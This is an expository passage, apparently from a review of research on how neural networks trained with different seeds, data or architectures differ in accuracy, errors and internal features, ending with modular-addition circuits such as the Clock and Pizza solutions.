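The first column shows considerable variation between runs for both models, but nearly all the variation in BERT-base is noise. The variation in BERT-large is real, though Jordan attributes it to unstable training, in which accuracy can differ by more than 15 points. It may therefore have more to do with failed runs than with a choice between good features.

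The same reasoning applies to the MNLI scores of McCoy and colleagues. If errors on different examples were independent, a disagreement rate of 6.9% on 9,815 examples would give a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, and 100 runs would typically span about 0.9 points. The actual runs spanned 1.2 points, so most of that narrow range could be noise. The HANS results vary far too much for this explanation, because independent errors on 1,000 sentence pairs could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, and the observed value was 17.

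Jordan also found real variation under such changes of conditions. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary test images and 0.257 on a set of sketches. He says the reason is unknown. One possibility is that, as with the two matching cues in the first section, runs weigh features differently, and this affects accuracy only where the features conflict.

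Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks were about equally accurate, but they did not all learn the same function. For example, 36.2% of them classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly.

The independence of the errors is evidence about feature selection. If half the networks recognised cars by their wheels and half by their windows, as in the multi-view theory, each network would correctly classify either all or none of the cars that show only windows. Any two such cars would both be classified correctly in 50% of runs, rather than the 25% expected if errors were independent. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of images in the CIFAR-10 test set, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by more than 2%. At least for this network and data set, changing the seed apparently does not cause large all-or-nothing differences in feature use that affect many ordinary test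 images at once. Small differences in how strongly each network relies on many features would fit his result better.

Differences between runs in properties other than accuracy can persist when the test data change. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311. Ginjala and colleagues checked their accent results by enlarging the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. This made the estimate for each run far more precise but left the variation between seeds almost unchanged, so test-set noise cannot explain that variation.

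### How differently models must be trained

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image models to see how larger changes to the training recipe than a new seed affect the errors. They paired a ResNet-50 with other models and counted the images that exactly one model of each pair classified correctly. For this comparison they used models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that the differences would not simply reflect gaps in accuracy.

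The count was lowest when only the seed differed. It rose when the networks had different settings, such as the learning rate, and rose further with different architectures and then different training objectives. It was highest when the training data differed as well. Two networks with different architectures can therefore make more similar errors than two trained on different data.

The most different pair was the ResNet-50, with 76.5% accuracy, and ALIGN, with 75.5%, which had learned to match pictures with text from the internet. Averaging their outputs gave 83.4%. CLIP, another model trained on pictures with text, did better than the ResNet-50 on images of man-made things but worse on images of nature. Models that differed only in architecture showed no such division by subject. The training data and objective seem to affect which kinds of image a model handles well more than the seed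 or architecture does. The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of data and objective, because the models that differed most usually differed in both.

Large language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, even though their architecture, training data and fine-tuning differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

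More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even if they came from different developers and had different architectures. Accurate models mostly fail on hard questions, and some of those have a particularly tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, so this agreement doesn't necessarily mean that better models are converging on the same function. It also means that random choice is too low a baseline. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's preference for certain answer positions. It found some sign of shared confident errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, but the evidence was weak because there were only 46 questions.

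*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found a stronger result. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. Shared errors partly explain this, but a simple vote also gives weak models as much influence as strong ones.

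A language model can also give different answers to the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore samples several answers from each model and compares every answer from one with every answer from the other. It then takes the pairs of answers with at least one wrong and calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way.

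### Abilities that only some runs acquire

So far, most differences between runs on familiar data have been small and gradual. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found abilities that networks acquire with some random seeds but not others. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with network size, so a researcher who trained only one network of each size could mistake the change for a sudden leap in ability.

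Their experiment with English questions comes closest to a choice between features. The network has to turn a statement such as "The dog will sleep" into "Will the dog sleep?". It could move the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and the training examples for this task fit both rules. The rules give different results for "The dog that can bark will sleep". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can bark sleep?".

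Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks in each condition, each from a different random seed. When the networks had six layers and the training text mostly favoured the correct rule, most scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, but some scored 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. The extra layers thus made each network more consistent, but different networks still learned different rules.

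The researchers also tested pretrained language models from the Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the mixture was questions, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored near 0% and another that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The first group had failed to learn the answer format, so the split is weak evidence about the copies' knowledge. The split was not visible in the training loss. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format.

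### Language models trained from scratch

Repeating all of pretraining takes a lot of compute, and most studies that do it use fairly small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) released 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training followed a very similar course in most runs, with a few outliers.

The runs can also share a temporary fault. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested nine of the 160-million-parameter models on a task in which the text repeats one name and the model should continue with the other. At one stage of training, all nine chose the repeated name more often than the correct one, which put their accuracy below chance. Accuracy at this low point averaged 27.7% and ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% across runs. The fault appeared whether the runs differed in initial weights, data order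 or both.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that different training runs assign to the next token. At first the runs gave nearly uniform probabilities. They then quickly became more alike, moved apart again, and finally converged slowly. This last phase was faster in larger models and never occurred in the smaller ones. Runs agreed more on common words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry most of the meaning. A disagreement rate averaged over all words can therefore hide considerable differences on the rarer ones.

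Tests of grammar show a similar pattern. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training conditions. On a 0-to-1 score derived from accuracy, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02. The gaps were larger for phenomena that the models had learned less well, averaging 0.177 for one with a mean accuracy of 75.2%. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model. Their average scores on a group of general tasks were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, and their scores on a grammar test had a spread of 1.6 points.

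Most of these comparisons use average scores, which can hide differences on individual questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned models that are both 60% accurate but give the same answer to only 20% of the questions.

### From answers back to features

Different answers show that two networks learned different functions, but not whether they use different features. The best and worst BERT networks may use different features, or they may both use shared words and word order but weigh them differently. The experiment that altered the time of day in hospital records gives more evidence about features, because changing that one property of the input changed the predictions.

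Agreement is just as hard to interpret. Two language models that give the same wrong answer may have learned the same error, or they may have reached the answer in different ways. Finding out whether shared errors come from shared features requires comparing the networks' activations.

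## Repeated training compared by internal features

To compare the activations of two networks, researchers first have to work out which parts correspond. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 12 in one network might correspond to neuron 207 in another. It might also correspond to several neurons together. Researchers usually find these matches by running both networks on the same inputs and looking for parts that respond in the same way.

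### Matching neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared four convolutional networks that they had trained on ImageNet from different initial weights. The networks' accuracies ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in the same layer of another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The best matches had correlations close to 1, and the worst about 0.3. The researchers concluded that the networks share a core of features, but each also learns some rare features that another lacks. On average, neurons matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

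A neuron without a match does not prove that the other network lacks the feature. Suppose one network has a neuron that responds to e and another that responds to h, where e and h are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. A second network might have one neuron for e + h and one for e − h. Each pair determines the other exactly, yet no neuron in the first network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the second. Li and colleagues found signs of this, with groups of neurons in different networks often covering the same space of responses even though the single neurons did not match. They also suggest that one network might use six neurons for human faces and another five, which would leave the sixth without a partner. Matching single neurons therefore tends to exaggerate the differences between networks.

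### A table of networks, images and features

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, compared directions in the activations instead of neurons. They trained 20 ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 84.5%. Each network had its own seed and its own random 45,000 of the 50,000 training images, so the seed alone does not account for the differences between them.

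Jiang and colleagues ran the 10,000 test images through every network and recorded the activations just before the output layer. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. They kept the top 50 directions of each network, which were enough to preserve its full accuracy. They then grouped directions from different networks whose responses to the test images correlated strongly. The 1,000 directions formed 680 groups, so at least 360 groups must contain only a single direction from one network.

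Finally, they counted a group as present in an image if the image produced a strong response along any of the group's directions. The result is a three-dimensional table called the interaction tensor, in which an entry is 1 if the network has the group and the image contains it, and 0 otherwise. Jiang and colleagues call the groups features, but a group need not correspond to a property such as wheels. Below, "group" means a set of matching directions.

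In this table, they report that a few groups are present in thousands of images, while many others are much rarer. Training produces this distribution, since the rare groups are far more common in untrained networks and become rarer after a single pass through the data.

Images that nearly all the networks classify correctly contain fewer groups than images that many networks get wrong. The easy images tend to show an object in a typical pose, while the images with the most groups show odd examples or unusual viewpoints. The lower counts for easy images conflict with the multi-view theory, in which an image with more features is easier to classify. As with Kang and Kim's counts, the conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the count for an image pools the groups of all 20 networks. A strange image could get a high count only because the networks respond to it in many different ways.

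Groups that are present in more images also occur in more networks, which suggests that networks are more likely to learn common features. However, some of this correlation comes from the method. A direction counts as present in 10% of images on average, and a group counts as present in an image if a direction from even one network responds strongly. If a group had ten directions that responded independently, it would be present in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of images. The directions in a real group are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but larger groups would still tend to be present in more images.

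Networks that share more groups also make more of the same mistakes. Pairs with many groups in common consistently had a high rate of shared mistakes, but the rate varied widely among pairs with few. A comparison of more than 20 different architectures found the same pattern, except that pairs with very few shared groups mostly had low rates. This is some of the most direct evidence that differences inside networks are correlated with differences in their answers. The shared groups may not cause the shared mistakes, since similar training could produce both.

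### Features as random draws

Jiang and colleagues turned these patterns into a simple mathematical description of a task with two classes. A share p_d of the images contain n_d features each, drawn at random from the t_d common (or "dominant") features of their class. The remaining images contain n_r features each, drawn from t_r rare ones. Each network learns c_d common and c_r rare features per class, also at random. It classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and guesses otherwise. Its expected accuracy is

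p_d · [1 − ½ · C(t_d − c_d, n_d) / C(t_d, n_d)] + (1 − p_d) · [1 − ½ · C(t_r − c_r, n_r) / C(t_r, n_r)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each fraction is the probability that the network has learned none of the features in an image, and ½ is the probability of a wrong guess. With the values that Jiang and colleagues use as their starting point, the calculation is:

| | Images with common features | Images with rare features |
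|---|---|---|
| Share of all images | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Features that exist per class | 20 | 180 |
| Features in each image | 5 | 10 |
| Features the network learns per class | 7 | 3 |
| Chance that the network knows none of them | 0.083 | 0.842 |
| Accuracy | 0.9585 | 0.5792 |

The overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9585 + 0.3 × 0.5792, or about 0.845. About four fifths of the errors are on the images with rare features.

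With the same numbers, two networks would share an average of 7 × 7/20 = 2.45 common features per class, about a third of the common features each has learned. They would share an average of only 3 × 3/180 = 0.05 rare features per class, so they would almost never learn the same ones. This description predicts that networks overlap much more in some features than in others, unlike the multi-view theory, in which the features of a class are about equally strong.

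Jiang and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier finding that two networks trained in the same way disagree on about as many test images as either one gets wrong. With two classes, this means each network shares about half its errors with the other. The finding lets engineers estimate a network's error rate without labels.

To calculate agreement, they assume that when neither of two networks recognises an image, the networks make the same guess 90% of the time if they share at least one feature. With the values in the table, the networks disagree on 11.7% of images, and each is wrong on 15.5%. If they guessed independently, they would disagree on 20.2%. The disagreement rate would equal the error rate if the guesses matched about 72% of the time. The framework can therefore produce the earlier finding, but only with the right assumption about how networks guess, and it doesn't explain why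 they would guess that way.

Jiang and colleagues then tested two predictions. They expected that merging the ten classes into two, three or five larger ones would leave the gap between agreement and accuracy about the same, because the images do not change. They also expected the gap to change if they sorted the images by how blue they are and trained on each fifth separately, because the fifths could contain different proportions of rare features. The gap was 4 to 5 percentage points for the merged classes and 5 to 10 for the fifths sorted by blueness, which seems to confirm both predictions.

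The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Agreement had a standard deviation of 5 to 8 points in the experiments with merged classes and 11 to 15 points in those with the blue groups, which is larger than the differences of interest. The networks trained on the blue groups also made about twice as many errors, which leaves more room for a gap. As a share of the error rate, the gap was 18–26% for the merged classes and 15–24% for the blue groups, so the two hardly differed by this measure. Jiang and colleagues also say the gap was largest for the least blue images, which look more varied, but their figures show a larger gap for the middle fifth.

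A more basic objection is that the features depend on the method used to find them. If e and h vary equally, principal component analysis could return e and h for one network but e + h and e − h for another, and a strict threshold would then put all four directions in separate groups. Jiang and colleagues found the same four patterns with other thresholds and with 30 directions per network, which answers the objection to those settings but not to the method itself.

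Their groups also do not much resemble the features in the multi-view theory, each of which identifies a class. Random images that contain a given group have nothing obvious in common, and the most frequent groups often appear in all but one or two classes. Combinations of groups seem more meaningful, since images with nearly the same set usually show similar objects. The experiment therefore shows that networks share some directions and not others, but it does not show how many properties, such as wheels, each network has learned.

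### Universality in language models

Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed that features and circuits are universal, meaning that similar ones form in different models. They imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that would apply to every model (quoted in Trott, 2025, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*). If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models individually and hope that these stopped changing every year.

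Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out that models could share a function, an algorithm, information or individual components, which is close to the four meanings of a canonical solution. They tested whether models share individual neurons, using five training runs of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, that differed only in the seed. For each neuron, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other runs over 100 million tokens of text. As a baseline, they repeated the search after replacing the other network's neurons with random mixtures of them. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

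In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and higher, at 4.16%, in the small GPT-2. Many of the universal neurons respond to something simple. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds most strongly to that letter. Others respond to text about medicine, or to any token that follows a comma.

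A neuron that matched well in one of the other networks usually matched well in all of them. The correlations of a neuron's best and worst matches across the other networks differed by only 0.05 on average, or about 0.1 for universal neurons. If each network drew its features at random, with the 35% chance of learning each common feature given by the table above, many features would occur in only one or two of four other networks. The result looks more like a small core of features that every run learns and a large remainder that no other run reproduces neuron for neuron.

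Neurons without a match in another run may still represent features that the runs share, because single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Another network could represent all four with different neurons. Matching neurons therefore gives a lower limit on what the runs share.

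Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five training runs of the small GPT-2 model. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. They also report that setting the outputs of these neurons to zero changed the model's predictions a lot, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. This second result needs repeating, because the other neurons make up about 95% of the total and it is hard to see how a model could lose them all and hardly change. If it holds, it would be strong evidence that the model's predictions depend mainly on the universal neurons.

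Other studies have compared attention heads, the components that determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 26 designs, with 50 seeds for most designs and five for the largest. They scored how closely each head's attention pattern matched that of the most similar head in the same layer of another run, with 1 meaning identical. In one eight-layer design, the average score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. Longer prompts lowered the scores. Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW raised them considerably in the deeper models but hardly affected how well the models predicted text. The seed's influence on the heads therefore depends on the training settings.

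These scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Gurnee and colleagues note that heads often direct all their attention to the first token of a text, and two heads that do this will look alike whatever else they do. A score of 0.70 could therefore overstate how similar the heads are.

Trott examined attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads appeared at almost the same time in every run, after about two billion tokens, and slightly earlier in larger models. In the smallest model, however, they formed in the third layer in some seeds and in the fourth in others. Trott observed only where the heads attended and did not test what the models used them for.

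Information can also be more alike than behaviour. van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on their Pythia models for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, and obtained similar scores for different seeds. But the models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

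which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical answers. Between seeds it was about 0.5 at the end of training. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, this means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Kappa had peaked at about 0.7 early in training, which fits the finding of Fehlauer and colleagues that runs first become more alike and then move apart. The probes show only that each model represents the same linguistic information, not how it uses it.

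Together, these studies support a weak form of universality, in which different runs form similar kinds of components in a similar order. They give little support to a periodic table of individual neurons or heads. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn against treating the remaining differences between runs as noise. Researchers who average over seeds in effect assume that these differences need no explanation, but there is evidence that runs which generalise differently also differ internally.

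### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) made the broader claim that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if they have different architectures and one processes images while another processes text. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis and suggest it happens because the models converge on a shared statistical model of the world.

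Two kinds of similarity measure matter for the argument. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each pair of inputs looks to one network with how similar the same pair looks to the other. Its simplest version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where each row of X and Y contains the two networks' activations for the same input, after subtracting the average, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The other kind uses nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the ten other inputs with the most similar activations in each network and calculates what share of these the two lists have in common.

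Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the evidence from CKA is mostly an artefact of model size. If two networks' activations are random noise, with d numbers for each of n inputs, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 numbers per input, it is about 0.5, although the networks have nothing in common. Width alone therefore raises the score. The nearest-neighbour measure has a chance level of 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any width. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score.

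Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling one network's inputs 200 times, so that a picture no longer goes with its own caption, and recalculating the highest score each time. They take the level τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescale the real score s as (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 pictures with text. The table shows how strongly similarity to the image models correlated with how capable the language models were:

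| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After correction, the trend in nearest neighbours remained, but a version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no similarity. The models place the same inputs near one another, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They regard it as a weaker form of the Platonic one, because networks with the same distances between all inputs would also have the same neighbours.

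Later papers question how much even this establishes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local agreement and global disagreement is hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity holds only for nearest neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and argues that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to look at how models use their representations in tasks.

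The nearest-neighbour trend survives, which is good evidence that capable models have something in common. But the hypothesis is about a trend across models, and models can become more alike on average while any two still differ in many of the features they use.

### How a high score can hide missing features

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and a rare feature contributes little variation because it is usually absent. Suppose two networks share ten features, each active on half of all inputs. Each network also has 50 features that the other lacks, each active on 1% of inputs. If all the features are independent, equally strong when active and at right angles, a common feature has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a rare one 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. CKA then depends on the squares of these variances:

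CKA = 10 × 0.25² / (10 × 0.25² + 50 × 0.0099²) ≈ 0.992

The two networks look almost identical, even though each lacks 50 of the other's 60 features. The missing features are not negligible, since about 40% of inputs contain at least one of the 50 that a given network has and the other lacks.

This could partly explain why Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output, was much more stable across seeds than the attention heads. They measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads by their attention patterns, so the scores are not on the same scale. They did not test whether rare features differed.

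Any measure can miss differences between networks, depending on which inputs are sampled. A feature that occurs in one input out of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,024. If it appears in one input, it barely changes the average over the sample.

Comparing networks by nearest neighbours has a further weakness when features are redundant. A network that relies on wheels and one that relies on windows will both place an ordinary photograph of a car close to photographs of other cars, so the neighbours found by the two networks could match almost perfectly even though the networks use different features.

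## Small networks whose solutions are fully understood

For a few small tasks, researchers can test a network on every possible input and work out from its weights how it computes each answer, so they don't have to guess which parts of two networks correspond. The best-studied of these tasks is addition modulo a prime number p. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

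Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. The networks memorised these pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data but failed on the rest. Accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes, a delay that researchers call grokking. This happened only with regularisation, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. The training pairs alone therefore did not determine which function the networks learned.

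### Adding on a circle

The networks that generalised learned to add numbers much as a clock adds hours. The numbers from 0 to 112 can be placed around a circle, with each number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and p = 113. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the sequence goes around the circle. The computation for one frequency has three steps.

The embedding, a table of weights that turns each number into a list of values, gives cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the same for b. The attention layer and the neurons then combine these values into the position of the sum:

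cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare this position with that of every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the results, so that the score of c is approximately

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

with one term for each frequency k, each multiplied by its own weight. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, a sum of this form explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

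Any single frequency k from 1 to 112 would be enough to give the right answer. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only if k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. Because p is prime and does not divide k, this happens only if c is the correct sum. However, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only about 0.0015 below the correct answer's score.

More frequencies widen the gap because their near misses fall on different numbers. With frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost as high as the correct one, since 14 × 8 = 112. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The table shows the gap for the five frequencies in this network if they all have equal weight:

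| Frequencies | Closest wrong answer | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | off by 8 | 0.0015 |
| 14 and 35 | off by 16 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35 and 52 | off by 48 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | off by 16 | 2.41 |

A network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000 to make the correct answer 100 times as probable as the closest wrong one. With all five frequencies, a factor of 1.9 is enough. Weight decay penalises the large weights that a single-frequency network needs, so it favours using several frequencies.

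### One function from many sets of frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained the same network from five random seeds. All five learned this method, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine, so there are 56 distinct frequencies to choose from. Of the ten pairs of runs, three share one frequency and the others share none. If each run had drawn its frequencies at random, we would expect 2.8 shared frequencies over all ten pairs, so the observed three are about what chance would give.

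The five networks nevertheless compute the same function on every possible input, so the disagreement rate between any two runs is exactly zero, although most of them have no frequency in common. Their agreement follows from their average losses on the pairs they were not trained on, which were all below 0.00000025. A network that gets a pair wrong gives the correct answer a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that pair is at least 0.69. Even one such error among the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs would have raised the average loss to about 0.00008.

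The networks use these frequencies rather than just representing them. When Nanda and colleagues removed a network's own frequencies from its scores, the network did no better than guessing, while removing all other frequencies slightly lowered its loss. The main network's embedding also contained a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly used.

This is a real case of the triangle example from the first section, in which a network could count either sides or corners. The number *a* determines its position on all 56 circles, so no input can have conflicting positions at frequencies 14 and 35. Different feature subsets therefore can't produce different answers, and we can distinguish them only by intervening inside the network.

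It is also an exact tie of the kind that the multi-view theory assumes. For a prime p, relabelling the numbers turns any frequency into any other, so none is more predictive or easier to extract. The tie breaks if the modulus is not prime. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained several kinds of network on addition modulo 66 and found that they all favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66.

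### Networks that use every frequency

Some networks learn every available frequency rather than a subset. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency. They proved, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the winner is the one that starts out strongest and whose input and output waves are best aligned. This is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's race between features, but here a separate race takes place in each neuron. With 512 neurons and only 11 frequencies, each frequency wins in at least one neuron, so the network uses them all.

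Other work suggests that the complete set of frequencies is the natural solution for such networks. Gromov (*Grokking modular arithmetic*, 2023) wrote down the weights of a simple network that uses every frequency, and found that training leads to the same kind of solution. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a network with one hidden layer and a particular penalty on the weights, using every frequency gives the largest possible margin between right and wrong answers. If training maximises the margin, the feature subset is canonical in these networks, and the seed determines only which neuron handles which frequency.

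The transformers of Nanda and colleagues also had 512 neurons. If each neuron's frequency had been drawn independently from the 56 available, the chance of missing any frequency would have been about 0.6%, but the transformers used only three to five. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer is enough to reduce the number of frequencies a network uses from all of them to a handful, but they don't know why. A trainable embedding is a single table that supplies the inputs to all the neurons, so the frequencies may compete there before they reach any neuron. Whether this task has a canonical feature subset thus depends on a detail of the architecture.

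### Clock and Pizza

Networks can also differ in how they combine the two positions on a circle. The method above requires multiplication, as in cos(wa)cos(wb), which a transformer's attention layer can provide. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. When they replaced the attention with a constant, so that the network could only add the two embeddings before passing them to its neurons, the network learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

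A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b. This point lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. The neurons then work out which line it is on, or in other words which slice of the pizza it is in. The score for answer c becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero when a and b are exactly opposite, so the midpoint doesn't identify their sum. On an ordinary clock face, the centre is the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is prime, but for p = 59, k = 1 and a − b = 29 the first factor is only 0.027, so small errors elsewhere in the network can determine the answer.

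Other frequencies make up for this, because they put different pairs of numbers on opposite sides. A Pizza network got 32.8% of all pairs right when Zhong and colleagues reduced its embedding to one circle, and 91.4% with three circles. A Clock network with three circles got every pair right. After they isolated a circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

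Complete networks of both kinds reach 100% accuracy, so they compute the same function if we compare only their answers. Their scores differ because a Pizza network is less confident about numbers that are far apart.

Which of the two methods a network learned depended mainly on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied the proportions of constant and learned attention and found a fairly sharp boundary. Networks used the Clock method when learned attention dominated and the Pizza method when it did not. Wider networks needed more learned attention to use the Clock method.

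These results cover only networks whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had such embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the methods of these networks for later study. Most of the networks in this experiment were therefore not fully understood.

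### One description for all the variants

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same. They grouped the neurons of the first layer by frequency and studied the total input to each neuron before its nonlinear response. This input is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are phases that differ from neuron to neuron. They proved that only two arrangements are likely, provided the phases for a and b follow the same distribution. If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the group encodes the sum of the two positions, as in the Pizza. If they are independent, it encodes both positions separately. A pure Clock, which would encode only the position of a + b at this stage, is not possible under these conditions.

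In hundreds of trained networks, the phases were mostly equal whether the attention was constant or learned. Even Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network showed the Pizza's arrangement. Only networks that received a and b as separate inputs, without adding their embeddings, encoded both positions.

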